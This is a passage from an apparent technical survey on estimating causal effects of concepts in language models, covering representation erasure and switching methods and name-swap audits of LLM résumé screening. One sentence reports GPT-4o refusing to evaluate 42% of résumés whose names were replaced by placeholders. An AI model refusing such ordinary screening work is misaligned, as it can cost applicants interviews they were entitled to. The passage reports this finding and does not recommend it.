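$$\text{TReATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{l} \left| z_l(x_i) - z_l^{C}(x_i) \right|$$

If a real counterfactual text $x_i'$ exists for each text, the reference effect is

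$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{l} \left| z_l(x_i) - z_l(x_i') \right|$$

For the earlier example with three classes, either formula gives 0.6. The maximum is 2.

The reference effect compares one model's predictions on two texts, while TReATE compares two models' predictions on one text. This matters because TReATE uses absolute differences, so chance differences between the models can't cancel out. Suppose gender has no effect in a task with two classes, but chance differences in training raise each class's probability by 0.02 on half of the sentences and lower it by 0.02 on the rest. TReATE would then be 0.04 instead of zero. Comparing the original model with a copy that had the extra training but no forgetting would show how large this error is. Feder and colleagues define that comparison but leave it out of their tables of results.

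The new mood classifier can also compensate for the missing concept by relying more on other clues. TReATE therefore measures how predictions would differ if someone had built the model without the concept, which may differ from how much the existing model uses it.

### What CausaLM found

For gender and race, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", they could switch the gender by replacing "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he", or the race by replacing "Sara" with "Nia". The classifier had to choose among five moods. The correlation between gender or race and mood was almost zero in one version of the data, and about 0.07 and 0.24 in the other two.

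| Concept and its correlation with mood | Reference effect | CausaLM | Gap between group averages | Linear removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

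CausaLM's estimates are the closest to the reference in every row, and their largest error is 0.039. That is still large relative to a small effect. When there is almost no correlation, the estimate for race is more than three times the reference. Five of the six estimates are too high, as we would expect if chance differences between the two models inflate them.

The last column shows results for *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a 2020 method that trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction in the representation that the classifier uses, and repeats. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it doesn't preserve the control concepts. This may be part of the reason, but it is hard to see how it could turn an effect of 0.014 into an estimate of 0.591 when race and mood are almost unrelated. The comparison was also uneven, which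 may explain some of the excess. INLP worked on a single summary vector, followed by logistic regression, while CausaLM's classifier also used the representations of the individual tokens.

The experiment on adjectives used reviews labelled positive or negative. The reference text was the review with every adjective deleted, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". The control task was to identify the other parts of speech. CausaLM's estimates were 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603, against reference effects of 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634. The gap between group averages never exceeded 0.126. This is probably the fairest test of CausaLM, because the reference text lacks the concept entirely, just as the altered representation should.

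There were no reference texts for topics. An algorithm found 50 topics in 10,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. When CausaLM removed the topic most typical of film reviews, predictions changed most for film reviews (0.207) and least for electronics (0.140). The ordering makes sense, but it doesn't confirm that either number is right. Topics are also awkward to remove because their shares of a review add up to one, so a review that is less about films must be more about something else.

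Feder and colleagues varied the number of control concepts only for the film reviews. Adding a second control topic changed the estimated effect from 0.207 to 0.190 in the original data, from 0.260 to 0.247 with a weak correlation between topic and rating, and from 0.605 to 0.607 with a stronger one. They interpret the two decreases as a sign that the single control had left some confounding. They report no effect estimates without a control, so we can't tell how much the controls contribute overall.

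Feder and colleagues also checked whether the altered BERT had lost information about gender while keeping information about the control concepts. New classifiers could predict gender almost perfectly from the original representation, but only slightly better than chance from the altered one. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points. An auditor can run both checks without any counterfactual texts.

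These results are from 2021, and current language models can easily rewrite sentences like those in the templates. So it no longer makes much sense to train a second copy of a model to find the effect of changing "Sara" to "Dan". The case for editing the representation is stronger for style or topic, but CausaLM has the least evidence there.

### Forgetting gender or switching it

CausaLM treats a concept as either present or absent. This works for adjectives, since a text can have none, but gender is rarely absent from English sentences about a person, which usually contain "he" or "she". Feder and colleagues list as a limitation that their method removes gender from the representation, whereas their reference texts switch it from one gender to the other.

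Switching an attribute and removing it can have very different effects. Suppose a classifier gives a 60% probability of "joy" to sentences about women and 40% to the same sentences about men, with "no joy" as the only other class. Switching the gender changes the probability of each class by 20 points, so the effect, summed over both classes, is 0.4. A model that has forgotten gender would give 50% to everyone, so the effect of forgetting is only 0.2. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would be half the reference effect. The close agreement in the gender experiments may therefore be partly due to errors that happened to offset each other.

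An employer who plans to remove gender from a model's representations would want to know how forgetting gender affects the model's predictions, while an auditor who asks whether Emily would have scored higher as James needs to know the effect of switching gender.

Toker and colleagues avoided the problem by testing erasure only on medical posts, where a symptom can be absent. They used LEACE, a 2023 method that removes all linear information about a concept while changing the representation as little as possible. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.67 for having a language model rewrite the posts and 0.36 for the best of the matching methods. It ordered pairs of effects correctly only 46% of the time. Erasure may therefore give a poor estimate of a concept's effect even where removal is well defined.

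### Moving the representation to another value

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, switch the concept instead of erasing it. They split a representation *x* into a part $x^{\parallel}$ that a linear classifier could use to predict gender and a remainder $x^{\perp}$ that it could not. With two genders, $x^{\parallel}$ is a single dimension out of BERT's 768. They leave $x^{\perp}$ alone and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with the value that a linear regression predicts for texts of the other gender:

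$$x^{\parallel}_{\text{new}} = W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z)$$

Here *z* is the new gender, and *W* and *b* come from the texts that have it.

Suppose a text about a woman has $x^{\perp} = 4$ and $x^{\parallel} = 2.5$, both single numbers, and the regression predicts $x^{\parallel}$ as $0.5x^{\perp}$ for women and $0.5x^{\perp} - 4$ for men. The male version then has $x^{\parallel} = 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = -2$, whereas erasing gender would have set $x^{\parallel}$ to 0.

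But if we "switch" the text to female, which it already is, the formula gives 2 rather than 2.5. So half a point of the 4.5-point change in $x^{\parallel}$ doesn't come from gender. Comparing the two predicted values, 2 and −2, would remove it. Lemberger and Saillenfest accept losing the extra half point because their structural causal model gives each gender its own independent noise. Under that assumption, we can't tell from a text about a woman how far its male version would be from the average. They argue that nothing about how people write texts justifies a fixed link between the two versions' distances from their averages. This seems doubtful for a name swap, because the two versions share nearly all their words and probably much of what makes them unusual.

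They tested the method on 40,000 new template sentences, each about a person in one of five moods. Each test sentence had a real counterfactual, such as one with "Heidi" changed to "Hugh" and "her" to "him". In the correlated training data, 80% of the joyful sentences and 20% of the others were about a woman or, in the race experiment, an African American. The effects below use half the sum of the absolute differences, so the maximum is 1:

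| Attribute and training data | Effect from edited texts | Effect from moved representations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, correlated with mood | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, correlated with mood | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The method does reasonably well when the classifier has learned to associate the attribute with a mood, although it overestimates both effects. With balanced training data, it misses nearly all of the effect of editing the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest expected an estimate near zero in this case because the classifier has no bias to find, but editing the names and pronouns still changed the predictions. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes BERT's representation in many directions, while the method changes it in only one. The missing effect could come from signs of gender that a linear classifier can't detect, or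 from quirks of individual names. Swapping one woman's name for another would help to distinguish these explanations.

On the restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*, moving the representation from bad to good food raised the predicted rating by 2.15 stars, compared with 1.83 for the human edits. For service, the increases were 2.02 and 1.36 stars. The estimates ranked the four aspects correctly, but the one for service was 49% too high, which makes it a weak basis for saying how much service matters.

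The method was more useful for finding where a bias lies. On the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, it recovered 8 of the 10 pairs of occupations that they had found by swapping gender words. In the strongest case, 38% of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after the switch to female had originally been labelled as architects.

### Did the intervention work?

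An intervention on a representation can fail to change the intended property fully, or it can change other properties as well. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how thoroughly an intervention changes the intended property (*completeness*) and how well it leaves other properties alone (*selectivity*). They do this with separate classifiers, called validation probes, which they train on different data from the intervention.

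After a switch, the probe should be certain of the new value. After a removal, it should give every value the same probability. Let *d* be the *total variation distance* between the probe's probabilities and this goal, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a property with *k* values,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - d \ \text{ (switch)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d \ \text{ (removal)}$$

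If the probe still gives "woman" 80% and "man" 20% after someone removes gender, *d* is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. If it gives "man" 90% after a switch from woman to man, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for another property, scaled so that the largest possible change gives a selectivity of zero. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method that does nothing gets a low score despite its perfect selectivity.

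Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT and English grammar. In "the boy with the keys", followed by a missing verb, BERT should predict "locks" and not "lock", because the subject is singular. The interventions targeted the number of the subject ("boy") and should have left the number of the nearer noun ("keys") unchanged. The scores below are for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

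| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Comparing AlterRep with INLP is especially informative because both use the same linear classifiers. AlterRep, which pushes the representation to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries, switched the attribute completely. INLP, which removes the directions the classifiers use, did not fully remove it. No method was reliable in every layer, though. Nonlinear switches did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

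Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in removal itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes the subject plural, but the subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural. The probes were trained only on representations of real sentences, so their predictions after a removal may be unreliable, and the low completeness scores could partly reflect this. Even so, removal would remain a doubtful way to estimate effects. Unless researchers retrain the classifier under study, as CausaLM does, it hasn't been trained on representations with an attribute removed either, and its predictions may be just as unreliable.

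The evidence covers one model, one grammatical task and two properties with two values each. An intervention on gender could damage the model's representation of many more properties of a résumé, but a selectivity score covers only those for which someone has trained a probe.

### Erasure and steering in newer work

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses the same mapping to erase gender and to switch it. The method first predicts the gender in a representation, then applies a transformation specific to that gender. These transformations bring the representations of men and women into one shared distribution, where gender is no longer predictable. To switch a woman's biography to a man's, the method applies the women's transformation and then the inverse of the men's, so a biography and its counterfactual have the same erased representation. If the method predicts the wrong gender, it moves the representation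 in roughly the wrong direction.

Erasure reduced performance in this study too. Classifiers trained on the erased biographies identified 70% of occupations correctly, compared with 80% for those trained on the originals. Some loss is unavoidable when occupation and gender are correlated, so a change in predictions after erasure can't be attributed entirely to gender.

Saillenfest also decoded the switched representations back into text, which lets a reader see what changed. The test used 628 short biographies. The table shows the share of gender words that matched the new gender and the overlap in wording with a rule-based swap of the original, on a scale from 0 to 100:

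| Source of the representation | Correct gender words | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Text with gender words swapped | 98% | 79 |
| Shift by the difference in group averages | 46% | 61 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60 |
| *MUtE* | 85% | 33 |

The two linear methods in the middle rows often changed too little. For one mathematician, linear optimal transport produced "He received her BA". *MUtE* got both pronouns right but moved Mercyhurst College from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented an "Eric University". Saillenfest attributes its low overlap to a deeper intervention that preserves the core meaning. But the swapped texts in the first row reached 98% with an overlap of 79, so changing the gender doesn't require changing so much of the text. If a classifier's prediction changed for this mathematician, the cause could be the invented university rather than the gender.

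Recent studies also change concepts by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while a model runs. *Ablation* removes the activations' existing component along that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both to the direction that represents which language a model writes in. As a control, it adds random directions of the same length as the steering change. If a random direction changes the output just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than the concept. The same control would suit an estimate of gender's effect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests both kinds of intervention on the same representations of biographies and tweets, using separate classifiers to check whether the sensitive attribute has shifted and whether the information needed for the task has survived.

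Steering can also produce the texts for a causal study. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The method strengthens one feature while a language model writes a comment, and the resulting text becomes the treatment in a later experiment. The size of the change is scaled to the size of the activations, which makes layers and models easier to compare. The method also adds back the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that this error doesn't become an extra change. People can read the text for off-target changes before using it to estimate an effect.

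## Auditing résumé screening by language models

Audits of résumé screening test whether the race or gender that a name suggests changes a language model's decision to interview an applicant, and through which causal paths. Economists swapped names on résumés to test human employers long before anyone tried it on language models.

### The experiment behind the design

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in reply to job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*,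 an NBER digest of the study.

The name also changed how employers responded to the rest of the résumé. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, better résumés received 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when they had White-sounding names, but not significantly more when they had Black-sounding names. Because of this interaction between name and quality, the gap found in an audit can depend on whether the résumés used are strong or weak.

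The experiment identifies the effect of a name. Whether that counts as an effect of race depends partly on one's position in the debate about race as a cause, and partly on what else the names suggest, such as class, age or country of origin. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class, but they studied human employers two decades ago, and a language model may respond to the same names differently. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to one clean attribute. Using many names averages out the quirks of each one, but doesn't remove what they have in common. If most of the Black names on a list also suggest a poorer background, the average still includes the effect of that background.

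Names are also only one way to signal a group, and a model that ignores them could still penalise a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male", and its conclusions about bias vary with the cue.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a version of the field experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model received one applicant at a time and had to output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.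 A second audit compared men's and women's names in the same way, with 48,048 pairs per model.

The gaps below are in percentage points. A positive number favours White names or men's names.

| Model | Released | "Yes" rate | White minus Black (95% interval) | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
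| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
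| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

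(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is a year too early.)

Each gap comes from the pairs in which the two names got different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both names got the same answer.

Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal of bias between model generations. The evidence for the older direction comes from a single model. The evidence for the newer direction is much stronger, since none of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. They suggest that changes in how companies align models after initial training caused the shift, but they didn't test this. Release date doesn't fully explain the shift, because two Llama models released four months apart differ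 by almost 3 points.

They also point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that a 2022 field experiment found among large American employers, but this comparison is misleading without the base rates. GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for 91% of applicants, so White names received only about 2% more callbacks than Black names, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago. But it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones. These data don't show what the gap would be if an employer told the model to select only one applicant in ten.

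GPT-oss-120b output "yes" for 13% of applicants in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, although both audits used the same advertisements and instructions. Whatever caused this 32-point difference had a far larger effect than any name in the table.

The same model's average race gap was close to zero, but its answer changed with the name in 12% of pairs, about equally often in each direction. The names may have mattered in ways that cancelled out, or the model may have given different answers on different runs. Gao and colleagues turned off random sampling, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. Running each résumé twice under the same name would have distinguished between the two explanations.

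### Removing the name in a Japanese audit

Most audits use American names and résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired 12 men's names with 12 women's names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored each résumé for two jobs, under all 24 names and in three conditions, for a total of 43,200 calls.

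The models rated résumés with women's names 0.162 points higher than those with men's names on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). The gap was largest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.023 points, and the interval for this reduction included zero.

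In the third condition, a program replaced the name with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 of a 0.139-point gap among the four models that Hoffstedde and colleagues could analyse, which they call the clearest evidence so far that the name carries the bias. But the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so replacing it made them identical, and any remaining gap could only have been noise. The result confirms that the edit worked as intended, but it doesn't show that deleting names would remove gender bias from real applications, which contain other signs of gender.

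The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that had a placeholder instead of a name. An employer who anonymises applications should check for this, since a refusal could keep an applicant from getting an interview.

### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

Other audits have found that models penalise Black applicants, and some have found bias both for and against them in the same study. These audits differ in their models, résumés, cues and measures all at once, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference explains the disagreement.

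The job advertisement is one likely reason. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied its language while keeping the applicant's qualifications the same. Some advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and others used words like "collaborative" and "supportive". For race, they compared "inclusive" advertisements, which welcomed underrepresented groups, with "exclusionary" ones, which asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Six small models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to the applicant, from 1 to 10:

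| Language of the advertisement | Average scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Men 6.85, women 6.72 | +0.13 |
| Collaborative | Men 7.11, women 7.53 | −0.42 |
| Exclusionary | White 6.16, Black 6.25 | −0.09 |
| Inclusive | White 7.16, Black 8.45 | −1.29 |

Two auditors who tested the same models with different advertisements could therefore report opposite gender gaps. However, the gap with competitive language is small, and the main tests compare competitive and collaborative advertisements separately for men and for women. An auditor would also want a test of the change in the gap, which was about 0.55 points. Job titles differed between the two kinds of advertisement too, but women's scores still shifted more than men's when the models saw no title.

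Black candidates' scores fell by more than White candidates' with exclusionary language (2.20 points against 1.00). Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that such language penalises non-White candidates. However, White candidates had the lowest average of the four racial groups with both kinds of language, so the other groups lost most of their advantage but still scored higher.

The study used explicit labels such as "Female" instead of names, and it tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its results make the advertisement a plausible source of disagreement between name audits, but they don't show that the advertisement caused any particular disagreement.

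### How much the result depends on the audit

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question determines an audit's result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and fixed the main test before collecting any data.

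Each domain had 12 base applications, and each appeared under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names (0.002 to 0.092) and a callback rate 0.2 points lower (−0.5 to +0.2).

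A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, they recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the original ranking test could have missed small effects. A larger follow-up on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions.

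The audit's own features had mixed effects:

- Position in the list mattered. The first of four applicants gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects included zero.
- Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for the decision through a software function instead of text.
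- Showing the same application four times under different names gave only ties. Models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference.

The title therefore overstates the findings. Position may affect these rankings more than race does, but the data don't establish this.

An audit that is balanced overall can still have confounding in a subset of its data, as happened in the rewording test. At first, one new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But the test's schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

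*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports much larger effects of position in a test of four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time if it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a position effect in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction for position and has to test every order.

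A change to a résumé can also affect a model's score without changing its yes-or-no decision. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version of the résumé. If a 12.5-point drop doesn't change the decision, a name effect of 2 or 3 points will not either. An audit of decisions would find no bias, which is correct for an employer that uses only the decisions but may not hold for one that ranks applicants by score.

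Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but they list some striking individual cases. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and there were similar differences in the other direction. Searching thousands of scores for the largest differences will turn up some like these even if surnames have no effect, so they are a reason to rerun those résumés but not evidence of caste bias.

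### Splitting an effect of gender into paths

Swapping the name on a résumé leaves out any effect of gender on the person's career. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) includes this effect by generating 60,884 résumés that match US population statistics, so education and experience differ between men and women about as they do in the workforce. The study separates the effect through qualifications, which an employer may be able to defend in court, from the effect through names and addresses.

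When two mediators interact, the effect through each path depends on which mediator changes first. Suppose men's qualifications add 2 points when paired with women's names and 4 points when paired with men's names. Yu and colleagues would average the two and report 3. The effects through the two paths then add up to what they call the natural indirect effect, called the total indirect effect (TIE) here.

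In 6 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute (gender or race) examined, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and the total effect was close to zero. An auditor who looked only at the total would have missed both effects.

Yu and colleagues' most surprising result is a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés had no photo and did not state the attribute. They suggest that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names and education, but an effect through those details should count as indirect. The text of each résumé depends only on variables the researchers recorded, so there would be no direct path if the mediators captured all of that information. A more likely explanation is that the analysis merged rare categories of some variables, which would make part of a name's effect look direct. The estimates may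 also be wrong for other reasons, since the researchers have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately added along a known path.

### When a summary carries the effect

Some employers use one model to summarise a résumé and another to judge the applicant, as in the earlier example of the leadership note. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied such a system with 1,073 synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and four models wrote 982,656 summaries in total.

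Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated how well the applicant suited the job. No summary contained a surname or gendered pronoun, and 99.6% also left out the first name. If a judge reads only the summary, any effect of the name on the judge's decision must therefore come almost entirely through the summary's description of the applicant.

Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, acted as judges and scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's result first and Gemma's second:

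| What the judge read | Average range over the eight names | Range of 2 points or more | Pairs of names with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 0.53, 0.35 | 5.4%, 8.1% | 5.6%, 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 0.74, 0.71 | 14.0%, 20.6% | 8.8%, 10.2% |
| The full summary | 0.47, 0.42 | 5.9%, 8.3% | 4.4%, 4.4% |

The last column is based on an assumed pass mark of 6 points. Eight names form 28 pairs, so if two names pass and six fail, the decisions differ in 12 pairs, or 43%.

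When judges read the résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentence, the group averages no longer differed significantly, but individual scores varied more. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability*. The same applicant can pass under one name and fail under another, but no group benefits on average, so an audit that compares only group averages would miss this instability.

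The range of eight scores will usually be above zero even if names have no effect, as long as the models' outputs vary between runs. To check how much of this instability the names cause, Nghiem and colleagues ran each summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the evaluative sentence, rerunning with the same name did too. Names therefore seem to matter mainly where the output was already unstable. The instability is still bad for applicants, but much of it is arbitrary and not a response to race or gender.

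The three rows describe three different systems, so subtracting one from another doesn't give a direct or indirect effect. If a judge sees both the name and the summary, an auditor can measure those effects by pairing each summary with each name, as in the screening example.

### When written reasoning carries the effect

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an applicant's name affects the model's answer through this text. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and selected eight résumés on which its answers varied from run to run. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and sorted the sentences into types, such as those calling the applicant overqualified.

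They then fitted a regression for each résumé. The treatment was a Black woman's name instead of a White man's, the mediators were 16 variables recording which sentence types appeared, and the outcome was the decision. On average, the sentence types mediated 77.5% of the name's effect, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

Macar and colleagues used resampling elsewhere in the study, but not for this regression. It compares reasoning that happened to contain a type of sentence with reasoning that did not. It therefore needs one of the usual identification conditions for mediation, that no unmeasured common cause affects both the sentences and the decision. The résumé can't be such a cause because it is the same in every run, but text the model wrote earlier in its reasoning can be.

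Suppose that half of the time, under either name, the reasoning happens to open on a doubtful note. The model says "yes" to the White man in 30% of runs with a doubtful opening and 70% of the others, and to the Black woman 6 points more often in both cases. The word "overqualified" has no effect on the decision, but it appears at these rates:

| | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful opening | 80% | 60% |
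| Other opening | 40% | 20% |

In a regression that leaves out the opening, "overqualified" seems to lower the chance of a "yes" by about 17 points, because the word is more common after doubtful openings. The word appears 20 points less often for the Black woman, so the regression attributes about 3.3 of the 6 points to it (0.20 × roughly 17). The estimated share of the effect that is mediated is therefore 56%, but the true share is zero.

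Macar and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always comes before a "no", but its causal effect is tiny because the earlier text has already determined the answer. To measure a sentence's effect, they held the earlier text fixed and had the model continue from just before the sentence and from just after it. This resampling removes the confounding by earlier text. Types of sentence with a more positive effect tended to be more common for the Black woman's name, but the correlation was only 0.25.

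The 77.5% is therefore better read as the share of the effect that the sentence types can predict. It is also an average of eight proportions, and a proportion becomes unstable when the total effect is small. An auditor could measure the mediated effect directly by taking the reasoning the model wrote under one name, placing it after a prompt with the other name, and sampling the answer many times.

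### A short protocol

An auditor who wants to test a screening model with name swaps can follow these steps:

1. Name the estimand before running anything. For example, it could be the average change in this model's "yes" rate, over last year's applications, when a name from list A replaces one from list B. Record the model version, the instructions and the job advertisements too.
2. Use many names, and check what else they suggest. If the effects of individual names vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, two names per group leave a standard error of 1 point however many résumés there are. Fifty names per group reduce it to 0.2.
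3. Vary the format. Ask for decisions and scores, try several advertisements, and show ranked applicants in every order. Use the same applications for each group every time.
4. Rerun some résumés under the same name to measure noise, and plant a known disparity to see whether the audit detects it.
5. Report intervals as well as significance tests. If the two names get different decisions in 6% of pairs, 500 independent pairs give a margin of about ±2.1 points, and it takes about 2,300 to reach ±1. Pairs that share an advertisement are not independent, so calculate the interval by advertisement.
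6. State which paths the result includes. A name swap covers whatever the model infers from the name, including any effect through a summary or reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. It leaves out the effects of race and gender on the applicant's career and on how the applicant wrote the résumé.

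## Measuring effects that pass through parts of the network

Swapping a name in the prompt can show that a model's decision depends on the name, but not which parts of the network carry the effect. To identify those parts, researchers treat a component as the mediator, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer. Each of these can be a mediator because it has an activation that depends on the input and affects the output. *Activation patching* measures the effect through a component by running the model on one prompt while replacing that component's activation with its activation from another prompt.

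### Two prompts, four runs

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their treatment replaces "nurse" with "man". If the mediator is a single neuron, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that", storing the neuron's activation and the two probabilities.
2. Do the same for "The man said that".
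3. Run the nurse prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the man prompt. The model computes everything after the neuron as usual. This run gives the natural indirect effect (NIE).
4. Run the man prompt again with the neuron's activation from the nurse prompt. This run gives the natural direct effect (NDE).

Let $x_0$ be the nurse prompt, $x_1$ the man prompt and $z(x)$ the neuron's activation on prompt $x$. The outcome $y$ is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportion of the baseline:

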